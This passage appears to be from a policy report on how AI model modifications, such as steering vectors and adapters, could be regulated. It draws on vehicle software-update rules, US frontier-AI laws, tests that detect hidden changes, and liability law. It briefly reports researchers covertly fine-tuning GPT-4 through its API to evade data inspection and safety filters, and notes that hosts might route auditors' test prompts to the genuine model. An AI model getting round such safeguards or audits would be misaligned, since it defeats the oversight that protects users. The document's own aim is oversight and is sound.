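The carmaker's engineers first identify the other systems that depend on lane-keeping, such as stability control. They then assess whether the update affects an approval. The table compares it with another update, which only corrects a spelling mistake on the dashboard:

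| What the manufacturer considers | Sharper bends | Spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether entries in the approval documents must change | Yes, from 2.5 to 2.8 | No |
| Whether the old test results still cover the car | No, the laboratory tested it at 2.5 | Yes |
| Whether a change in the car's functions affects its approval | Yes, the system now steers in bends it couldn't follow before | No |
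| What follows | An extension of the steering approval and a new RXSWIN | A record of the assessment, with the same RXSWIN |

For the lane-keeping update, the carmaker applies to the authority that approved the steering. The authority will probably want a technical service to test the car at 2.8. If the results are satisfactory, the authority extends the existing approval to the new software, and the carmaker doesn't have to repeat tests whose results the update couldn't have affected.

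Before sending the update, the carmaker identifies which cars should get it and checks that it is compatible with each car's last known hardware and software. A car with an older camera might need a different version. The carmaker also has to protect the update from tampering while it is being sent.

The driver must be able to find out what the update is for, how it changes the car, how long it will take and which functions won't work during installation. If installing the update while the car is moving could be dangerous, the carmaker must make sure nobody can drive the car until installation finishes. The car also needs enough power to complete the installation. If the update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state, and the driver must be able to find out about the failure.

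For both updates, the manufacturer records the purpose, the systems that may be affected, whether any of those systems have type approval, whether it asked an authority to approve the update, and whether the update passed its tests. Anyone who later doubts that the spelling correction was harmless can see how the manufacturer reached that conclusion. The documents on which the authority based its approval must remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

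The weak point is that the manufacturer decides whether an update needs approval. If its engineers wrongly conclude that the old tests still apply, the authority may not find out until it audits the records or something goes wrong on the road.

### Amendments under discussion in 2026

Type approval mainly concerns new vehicles, while national registration laws govern cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, listed the gap between the two as an open problem and called for harmonised laws that would allow registered vehicles to receive updates that affect their approval.

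Governments were still working on the rules for approving vehicle software updates in 2026, according to documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A proposal from May would add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 UN regulations, including those on steering and emergency braking. Manufacturers could then get separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones. They could also extend an approval for cars already on the road after they stopped making the model.

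At a meeting in February, the carmakers' international association, OICA, doubted the benefit of giving every regulation its own provisions and warned of circular references to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

Another dispute concerns who audits the manufacturer. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the update management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. In May, Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority should issue both the certificate and the approval. A UK paper from April had pointed out that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities. But the proposal makes sense, because an authority that sees only the procedures can't easily tell whether they led to the right decision about a particular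 car.

GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2025) lists a set of changes to the RXSWIN rules, known as the 01 series, on the November 2025 agenda of UNECE's vehicle forum. An April 2026 proposal would align the official guidance on Regulation 156 with these changes. An amendment adopted by the forum enters into force unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025).

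The discussion most relevant to AI may be the one about multi-stage vehicles, which one company builds and another completes. For example, a specialist might turn a van manufacturer's base vehicle into an ambulance. The working group on software updates is considering how Regulation 156 should apply in such cases, including simpler treatment for low-risk devices. The specialist is much more like a deployer than the van manufacturer is, since it changes a product that it didn't design and may not fully understand. But it normally finishes before the vehicle is registered, whereas a deployer can change a model at any time.

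### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can question the manufacturers afterwards.

Tesla itself certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began using a small number commercially in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the process and data behind the certification. The inquiry includes how far Tesla relied on treating some safety standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

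Manufacturers don't need NHTSA's permission for a software update either. Their main duty is to fix a vehicle once they or the agency find that it poses an unreasonable safety risk or fails a minimum standard, as NHTSA explains to car owners. If NHTSA finds a defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, the agency can consider forcing a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

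Carmakers can complete some recalls without owners taking their cars anywhere. In one recall, Tesla installed a software fix on all 25 affected cars before the deadline for notifying their owners. Tesla (2025) told NHTSA that it would not send letters because the law doesn't require them for cars that no longer need the fix.

The American system lets a manufacturer send out an urgent repair without waiting for an authority to approve it, but NHTSA may not test the repair until millions of cars have it.

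### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, but the driver still has to pay attention. NHTSA investigated crashes involving the system and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised to improve them with a software update.

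NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) as repaired with the update by the end of 2025.

By then, NHTSA had long doubted whether the repair worked. It opened a new inquiry on 25 April 2024, after 20 crashes and preliminary tests of updated cars, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, with the camera covered, the tests showed no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update.

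Tesla told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. CBT News describes one such setting, which drivers could change while driving. It determines whether the driver pulls a lever once or twice to switch on Autopilot. A driver who has to pull twice may think that automatic steering is on when only the cruise control is.

NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left other, apparently related updates out of the recall. The inquiry seems to be unresolved. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an undated copy of the agency's data, lists it as open, and no decision appears to be public.

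The 98.8% figure therefore measures how many cars had received the software, not how many drivers were using the safer settings. The clinic chain would face the same problem if it responded to the missing warnings by setting its steering strength to zero by default. With a tool such as vLLM Hook, individual requests could still override that default, and only the settings for each request would show how often they did.

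Other recalls have raised similar doubts. The robotaxi company Waymo updated all its affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. In October 2026, it had opened an inquiry into Ford's software fix for reversing cameras that froze, after five owners complained that their cameras still froze.

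Some inquiries end favourably for the manufacturer. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed a case covering nearly 2.6 million Teslas. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes, most at low speed and none causing injury.

Advance approval might have exposed the problem with Autopilot's warnings, but only if someone had thought to test the updated car with its camera covered.

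### When an owner or a workshop changes the car

A deployer that steers a downloaded model has more in common with a workshop that remaps an engine than with a carmaker. An engine controller looks up settings, such as the amount of fuel to inject, in stored tables of numbers. Remapping replaces some of these numbers, usually to increase power. The engine's parts stay the same, but the engine may pollute more or wear out sooner, and the manufacturer may never learn of the change.

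US law on such changes depends partly on who makes them. Section 30122 of title 49 of the US Code, part of the federal vehicle safety law, prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly making safety equipment inoperative. It doesn't cover owners who work on their own cars, although state law may still forbid what they do.

The ban protects only equipment or design features that a manufacturer installed to comply with a federal safety standard. A workshop could therefore break the law by disabling an airbag, but normally not by switching off an optional convenience feature. Remapping an engine is more likely to raise problems under the Clean Air Act, which bans anyone, including the owner, from disabling emission controls.

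Aftermarket driver-assistance software is an even closer parallel to a steering vector, since it changes how the car behaves on the road. In October 2016, NHTSA ordered the start-up Comma.ai to answer questions about the safety of a device that would let ordinary cars steer themselves on motorways. The company cancelled the product and soon afterwards published its software for anyone to use. Regulators can question a company about a product it plans to sell, but it is much harder for them to supervise everyone who installs free software or uses an open-weight model.

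In the EU, type approval places its main duties on the manufacturer, while national law largely determines whether a car can stay on the road after someone else modifies it. In Germany, a car's operating permit lapses if a modification changes the approved kind of vehicle, is likely to endanger other road users, or worsens its exhaust emissions or noise. The owner then needs an inspection and a new permit. Parts with their own approval can make this easier. EU type-approval law also allows the Commission to require authorisation for aftermarket parts that could seriously impair essential safety or environmental systems.

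| Who changes the car | United States, federal law | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, through an update | No prior approval, but a recall if the car is unsafe | Extended approval if the update affects an existing one |
| Workshop | May not knowingly disable required safety equipment or emission controls | Permit lapses if the change is likely to cause danger or makes emissions or noise worse |
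| Owner | The safety ban doesn't apply, but the emissions ban does | Same rule as for a workshop |

The German rule would probably work better for AI than the American safety ban. The clinic chain changed its own copy of a model, as an owner changes a car, but its patients bear most of the risk, so an exemption for owners would leave the patients unprotected. The German rule applies regardless of who makes the change or how small it is. In this respect, it resembles Hacker and Holweg's proposal to scan a modification for its possible consequences. Both have the same weakness, which is that they depend on somebody recognising the danger.

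### What would carry over to AI models

An identifier for the configuration in use would be fairly easy to adopt. For the clinic chain, it would have to cover the base weights, the steering vector, the layers it is applied to, its strength, the adapter, and the rule and threshold for any conditional steering.

A car normally keeps the same configuration until its next update, but the clinic's model could have a different one for each request. Six possible strengths, with the adapter on or off, make 12 configurations. Because the configuration could change between requests, the chain would need to save the identifier with every reply. An investigator could then find out how strongly the chain was steering the model when the model told the patient to wait. The identifier would show which test results to look for, but not that those settings were safe.

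Auditing how an organisation manages updates could also carry over from vehicles to AI models. An auditor could check every few years whether the organisation records its changes, tests them and can restore an earlier version. This would be a lot of work for a small clinic, but more practical for the outside partners that, according to the Menlo report, help most companies with further training, because one audit could cover changes for many customers.

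The method for deciding whether a change needs approval is much harder to transfer to language models. Regulation 79 identifies which properties of a steering system matter, so an engineer who raises the maximum sideways acceleration knows which tests to repeat. Correcting a spelling mistake on the dashboard is unlikely to affect the steering, because the two are largely separate. A language model has no such separation, as the side effects of Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector showed.

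If a manufacturer had to assess a steering vector under Regulation 156, it could rarely be sure that the old test results still covered the model. It would have to seek an extension for almost every vector unless the regulator listed the characteristics that matter. Such a list is feasible for a tool with one task. For the clinic's drafts, it could include the share of urgent messages that get the right warning. For a general chatbot, the list would be far longer and probably never complete.

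Vehicle rules also depend on the manufacturer keeping some control over its cars. Tesla knew which cars needed its update and could send it to nearly all of them. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has even more control, because it can replace the model for every customer at once. But the developer of a downloaded model usually has no list of the copies and no way to change them. If it discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a warning and a new version, but the clinic chain has to notice the warning, install the new version and test its own vector again.

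## Which duties fall on the developer and which on the deployer

The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train the very largest models, so a deployer that steers or adapts another company's model has almost no duties under them. Developers restrict modifications through their terms and by limiting access, but these restrictions have little force once somebody has downloaded the weights. From then on, only the deployer can test a change, record it and switch it off, so it makes sense for the deployer to have those duties.

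### Three ways to divide the duties

A government could regulate whoever modifies a model, require developers to limit risky modifications, or add no new rules and rely on guidance and the courts. Williams and colleagues compared these options and think a combination may work best.

Regulating modifiers directly lets regulators stop a dangerous change without waiting for the developer to act. If the law makes a developer train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and somebody else removes the refusals, rules that cover only the developer achieve little. Even a light duty such as registration would help regulators find out who is modifying models. Modifiers wouldn't have to repeat all of the developer's work. If the developer has written a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use), the modifier could meet its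 duty by showing that the case still holds.

Placing duties on modifiers is difficult because there are thousands of them, and many are small. Compliance costs could drive some out of the market, and AI start-ups made up about half of the new technology "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars) in 2024. Regulators would need more staff, and there may not be enough experts to write and check all the safety cases. Many modifiers also lack the access or knowledge to find the side effects of a change, so the law could require them to do something they can't.

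A government could reduce the burden by regulating only some modifiers. Williams and colleagues look for a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't cover too many people. None of their candidates has all four qualities, and several would miss the clinic chain's steering vector:

| Criterion | Does it cover the vector? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | Only if the chain is large enough | Poor guide to risk |
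| Control over the weights | Yes | Could unfairly penalise open models |
| Compute used for the change | No | Misses cheap changes that weaken safeguards |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | No, because the engineers didn't fine-tune | Misses other kinds of change |
| Altered safety features | Perhaps, if medical warnings count | Ignores how large the alteration is |
| Better results on benchmarks | No | Known only after the change |

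The criterion about safety features comes closest to the clinic's problem, but the engineers would have to test the model to know whether they met it.

The case for regulating developers is that they are few, usually well funded, and know their models best. The law could require them to test likely modifications before release, check who their customers are and watch what those customers use for training. It could also cap fine-tuning, for example at 10% of the original training compute, or hold the unmodified model to a stricter safety standard as a buffer against what others may do to it. Some developers already take such steps, so a law would partly standardise existing practice.

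But developers can't foresee every modification, and they can't monitor or limit what deployers do with a downloaded model. A compute cap, like the EU's threshold, would miss small changes, because 10% of the original compute is about 150,000 times what the clinic chain's adapter needed. Even closed models aren't fully protected. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, evading the inspection of their training data and the filters on inputs and outputs.

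Strict duties on developers could also prevent useful work. A developer that is held responsible for every modification may forbid them all, including those a security firm would make to improve a model's defensive skills. It might also store customers' conversations for long periods to show that it was monitoring them. A company could try to avoid the rules by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning that the parent is not allowed to do.

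The developer of an open-weight model can still test it before release with its safeguards removed. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could be exempt if such tests show that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk. The tests work for dangers that depend on a model's abilities, such as help with building weapons. They wouldn't protect the clinic's patients, because even a model with very little ability can tell a patient to wait.

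The third option has the advantage of leaving harmless modifications alone. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, already requires people to take reasonable care and can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw. Guidance doesn't need new legislation, and governments can use it to try out rules before making them binding. It could also help small modifiers press developers for information, and courts might consult it when deciding what reasonable care means.

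However, courts normally act only after someone has been harmed, and the injured person usually knows much less about the model than the companies do. Companies can ignore voluntary guidance, and small ones may never read it.

### Matching duties to control

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance in any case. If a government regulates developers, they want it to require developers to limit the risks of modification. They would regulate modifiers only if harm continued despite these measures and the original model was already regulated. The rules would cover only modifiers that knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had another reason, such as a warning from the developer, to think their change could create an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

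This restraint is reasonable while verified cases of harm are so scarce. But the word "knowingly" discourages deployers from testing their steering vectors. A deployer takes on duties if it discovers that its vector weakens refusals, and it can avoid them by never testing, since it can then truthfully say that it didn't know. A short mandatory test would remove much of this problem.

Hacker and Holweg propose that companies that modify a model should have some duties, but fewer than a model provider. A company that makes a substantial modification would have to assess its risks before release, in proportion to the change. A company that makes a minor one would have to consider and document the possible consequences, but wouldn't have to test the model first. Even this lighter duty would have required the clinic chain to document its change and consider what might go wrong.

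Which duties are realistic depends mainly on who holds the weights:

| Duty | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the base model with weakened safeguards | Developer | Developer, before release |
| Check who modifies the model and with what data | Developer | Nobody outside the deployer |
| Test the modified model in its actual use | Deployer, with access from the developer | Deployer |
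| Record each change | Both | Deployer |
| Withdraw a dangerous version | Developer | Deployer |

On this division, a deployer that downloads the weights takes on most of the work of making its changes safe.

### What developers do now

Developers that sell access to closed models can enforce their terms by cutting customers off. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, warn that "breaking or circumventing our rules and safeguards may mean you lose access". OpenAI also says it monitors compliance, and it offers customers moderation tools.

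On the same date, OpenAI began requiring approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports. An app that only builds a model into its own features doesn't need approval. A clinic chain could therefore build a drafting tool on OpenAI's API without a review, but a company that resold direct access to clinics would need one. The rule addresses the customers OpenAI can see least, those who reach its models through a reseller.

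Hosted fine-tuning allows closer screening, but the host has to do it on a large scale. OpenAI announced that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API since August 2023. Nobody could read that much training data by hand, so a host has to rely on automated checks, which the covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 defeated. Closing the service will end the problem for OpenAI, but customers will lose access to it. One customer complained in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, that the decision hurts the main appeal of using OpenAI.

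According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic has said that it monitors customers' activity, OpenAI has limited the rate of fine-tuning, and Google DeepMind has included buffers when assessing its models' capabilities. The firmest limit on deployers is probably technical, since an ordinary API doesn't expose the model's activations.

Open-weight licences are harder to enforce. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures, but the clinic's engineers only meant to reduce hedging, and Meta can't see what happens on the clinic's servers. Many other open models, including much of the Qwen family, come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who passes on modified files to mark them as changed. A steering vector in a separate configuration file leaves the model's files unchanged, and a clinic that uses the model only on its own servers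 passes nothing on. The chain could therefore comply with this licence without telling anybody about the vector.

Modifiers also need information from developers. Williams and colleagues want developers to explain which changes are likely to increase risk, use clear version names, recommend tests and warn modifiers whose changes look dangerous. OpenAI already advises customers moving to a newer model to run representative requests on both versions and compare the outputs. The same comparison would suit a deployer adding an adapter.

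EU law may discourage developers from helping deployers, because the original provider can avoid its duty to assist the new provider of a high-risk system by forbidding changes that would make its system high-risk. Adding a ban to the terms of service may take less work than preparing documentation, so the deployers who most need help could get a ban instead. CERRE points out that it is unclear where the ban must appear and whether the provider must back it up with technical barriers. A provider that supplies a component of a high-risk system may also have to help under Article 25(4), which has no similar exemption.

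### Three American state laws

California came close to regulating some modifiers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune an already covered model. That is about seven million times the compute of the clinic's adapter, so the bill was aimed at very large modifications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group on a new approach, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill.

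SB 53 became law in September 2025. MultiState (2025) describes the law's focus on developers as unusual, because earlier AI bills targeted deployers, such as businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow SB 53. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with the first state law to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

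All three laws regulate "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The clinic's model was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth of the threshold, so none of the laws applies to it or to anything the chain does with it.

Suppose instead that the chain adapts an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so the adapted model is still a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also reads the threshold as cumulative. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which California defines as a person who has trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The chain's adapter would need only a tiny fraction of that amount. The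 text published by the New York State Senate (2026) has the same definition, so the chain very probably has no duties in either state.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is less clear. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with computing power that meets the threshold, without specifying that this person must have used all of that computing power. Since the threshold includes the original training run, a lawyer could argue that anyone who trains an adapter for a frontier model is a frontier developer. The legislature probably did not intend this, because the law could then cover many small companies. The argument is weaker still for a steering vector made from averages, because making one involves no training.

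The difference could matter for a large modification. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. On a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer in California or New York, because neither used 10²⁶ operations itself. The second company probably is one in Illinois. The EU's fixed threshold leaves a similar gap when two companies share the training.

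A company that already trains its own frontier models must publish a transparency report before it offers customers a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The text doesn't require the company to have built the existing model itself. Such a company might therefore have to publish a report if it steered a rival's open-weight frontier model and sold access to it, while a start-up with no frontier models of its own would not.

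The laws don't define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and they must follow it. A large developer that steers its own model therefore has considerable freedom to decide whether the steering needs a new report.

These laws also concern harm on a larger scale. They define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. Harm to one patient who waits too long is far below this threshold. Developers must also report unauthorised changes to a frontier model's weights that cause death or injury. But a steering vector doesn't change the weights, and a deployer of an open-weight model normally has permission to modify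 it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

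The state attorney general brings cases in all three states, and in Illinois only the attorney general can do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In New York, a large developer risks the main penalties if it fails to publish a required document, misses a reporting deadline, makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework.

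The New York act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which can impose a fine of $1,000 a day on "any person" who operates a large frontier model without one. The fine presumably applies only to large frontier developers, because the same section requires the statement only from them, although "any person" read alone could include a deployer such as a clinic.

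The New York act also lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for an injury. A deployer that had steered the model would be the obvious person to blame, even though the act does not require deployers to test or record such changes.

More deployers will soon be working with models above the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If some of these are open-weight, deployers will be able to steer frontier models without having any duties under these laws.

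### What a change record would contain

A regulator that wanted to examine a deployer's changes would first need to know what they were. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from EU food law, under which a business must be able to identify who supplied a product and whom it supplied in turn. In the same way, a modifier could keep a record of the original model and of each change. For the clinic chain, the record might look like this:

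| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and hash of the weights file |
| Steering vector | Hash, layers and strength (α = 0.5) |
| Condition for steering | None |
| Adapter | Hash, rank and the name of the firm that trained it |
| Purpose and data | Less hedging, based on 100 confident and 100 hedged letters |
| Surrounding settings | System prompt, temperature and output filters |
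| Test results | Right warning in 190 of 200 urgent drafts before steering and 170 after |
| Dates and approval | When the vector was active and who approved it |

An inspector can use a hash to confirm that the vector on the server is the one in the record, much as checksums are used for vehicle software.

The hash alone doesn't identify the model's behaviour. The clinic's example vector, (2, −3, 0), adds (1, −1.5, 0) to the activations at a strength of 0.5. A vector of (4, −6, 0) at a strength of 0.25 adds the same amount but has a different hash. The same vector can also be safe at one strength and dangerous at another, so each change of strength needs its own entry.

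Most entries in such a record take only a few minutes, and software can fill in several of them. Saving a configuration number with each reply, like the identification numbers for vehicle software, would link the reply to the right entry. The deployer should also keep the record for some time after it stops using the model, because an injury may be discovered late. Illinois requires large developers to keep their full audit reports until five years after the model is withdrawn, which would be a sensible minimum here too.

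Hacker and Holweg also recommend audit trails, partly because they can protect a company in a later lawsuit. The same motive could tempt a company to leave out a change that looks bad, so an inspector needs some way to check the record.

### Detecting a change from outside

An outsider can sometimes detect a hidden change by comparing a service's replies with those of the unmodified model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops this idea to detect when hosting companies compress, watermark or fine-tune an open-weight model without telling their customers. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, collects several replies from each, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same model.

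Comparing one reply with another isn't enough, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. The test therefore compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

M = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

S is the average similarity of two replies drawn from the sets in brackets. If the models are identical, M should be close to zero.

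Suppose an inspector sends a message about chest pain to the clinic's base model and to its steered model, and counts two replies as similar (1) if they give the same advice and as different (0) if they don't. The base model advises getting help at once in 90% of replies and waiting in 10%. The steered model's shares are 60% and 40%. Then:

- S(reference, reference) = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- S(service, service) = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52
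- S(reference, service) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

M is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the inspector repeatedly mixes the two sets, divides them at random and recalculates M. Suppose there are only ten replies from each model, and one model's split nine to one while the other's split six to four. Random division produces a difference at least this large about 30% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the models differ. If 25 similar messages all showed the same difference, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

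Gao and colleagues compared the text of the replies, using a simple measure of how well two strings match. With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability of detecting a real change. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Replies from 11 of them differed from those of Meta's released weights. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be harmless compression, a hidden prompt or something worse.

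Later methods are cheaper or harder to evade. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and checks the probabilities the service reports for it. This method could detect one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but many services don't report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by using prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model shows up in the text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses the risk that companies might recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model.

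*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is more sceptical of text-based tests, which it found need many queries and can miss subtle substitutions. It also considered secure hardware that can prove which model it is running. This would help verify the weights, but the proof would also have to cover the steering settings.

These methods should in principle work for steering, because they use only the outputs or their probabilities. Conditional steering would be much harder to detect. If the clinic's vector applied to 2% of messages, a random sample of 100 would usually contain only a few affected messages, and 13% of the time it would contain none. The inspector would have to guess the condition and write prompts that meet it.

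The clinic's drafting tool also adds a system prompt and details from the patient's record to each message, so its drafts would differ from the bare base model's replies even if the chain had never steered the model. An inspector would learn more by rebuilding the configuration in the chain's change record and comparing its replies with the tool's drafts. If they matched, the record would probably be accurate for the messages tested. The chain would need to explain any differences.

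### Testing the base and modified models together

Detecting a change doesn't show whether it caused a particular problem, so Hacker and Holweg propose joint testing, in which the tester runs the same tests on the base model and the modified model and compares the results. In one of their examples, a company adapts a model to assess who can get car insurance, and the adapted model discriminates against some customers. If the base model does the same, the fault lies with the original provider. Otherwise, it lies with the customisation.

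The results are seldom this clear-cut. The clinic's base model gave the right warning in 190 of 200 urgent drafts and the steered model in 170. The individual messages might divide like this:

| | Steered model warns | Steered model doesn't warn |
|---|---|---|
| Base model warns | 168 | 22 |
| Base model doesn't warn | 2 | 8 |

The base model also missed 8 of the 30 warnings missing from the steered drafts. The vector probably caused most of the other 22, but some could be due to chance, since the steered model also included 2 warnings that the base model had missed. Missing warnings rose from 10 to 30, so steering accounts for about two thirds of the 30. To investigate the case of the patient who was told to wait, the chain could run the original message through both versions many times. If the base model nearly always included the warning and the steered model often didn't, the vector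 would be the likely, though not certain, cause.

When a deployer makes two changes, it has to test them separately as well as together. Suppose the rate of correct warnings is 95% for the base model, 85% with the vector, 94% with the adapter and 78% with both. The vector alone lowers the rate by 10 points and the adapter alone by 1, but together they lower it by 17, so the other 6 points come from their interaction. If an outside firm made the adapter and the clinic made the vector, neither could have found this 6-point loss by testing only its own change.

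Joint testing is only possible while the base model is available. If a developer retires a model that it runs on its own servers, customers can no longer compare their modified version with the original. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where providers would deposit original versions of their models. Storing the models is practical because the files range from gigabytes to terabytes, but they consider depositing the training data impractical. They also suggest a voluntary register in which companies would describe their modified versions.

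To encourage deposits, a new law could presume that the original provider was at fault if it had not deposited its model. The provider could rebut this presumption with documents, or by showing a neutral expert in confidence that the base model doesn't produce the harmful output. This seems fair for a closed model, because an injured person has no other way to test it. Even with the option of a confidential expert, a provider might hesitate to store its most valuable asset with someone else.

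Hacker and Holweg would accept a simpler routine for small companies, which would scan for consequences, follow codes of conduct and fill in standard templates. A deployer of an open-weight model can also keep its own copy of the original weights at almost no cost. The clinic chain already has a copy, and could set α to zero, unload the adapter and run the patient's message again.

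## Who is liable when a modified model causes harm

If the clinic chain's steering vector removed a warning and a patient was injured as a result, the chain would probably have to pay compensation under both EU and US law. The developer of a downloaded model has good defences, although in the United States it may owe part of the compensation if it failed to warn about such changes. A developer that sells a steering interface has weaker defences, because steering is part of its own service. No court appears to have ruled on steering yet, so these conclusions rest on statutes and on cases about machines, a newspaper and a chatbot.

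### What the Product Liability Directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It applies to products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May made one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

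Changing an old tool can bring it under the new rules. The recitals of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat a product that somebody substantially modifies through software as entering service when the change is made. If the chain's drafting tool has been running since the summer, adding a vector in January could therefore be enough to bring it under those rules.

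Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's own servers or in the cloud, and the recitals mention AI systems by name. But information is not a product, so the chain might argue that a bad reply is only information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The patient has a good answer, because a columnist wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the drafting tool generated its advice by running, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution".

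The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by a steered hiring tool would have to rely on other law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's purpose, its foreseeable use and the needs of its users, among other things. Not every error is a defect. In the earlier example, the clinic's base model missed 5% of the urgent warnings, and a court might accept that rate in a tool whose drafts a nurse checks. The steered model's 15% would be much harder to defend. A product isn't defective just because a better version exists, but the chain would struggle to explain why patients should expect so many more missed warnings in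 exchange for a brisker style.

### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Suppose the chain had bought a finished drafting tool and added its own vector. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Article 4(18) first refers to product safety law for what "substantial" means. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

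- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee the change.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

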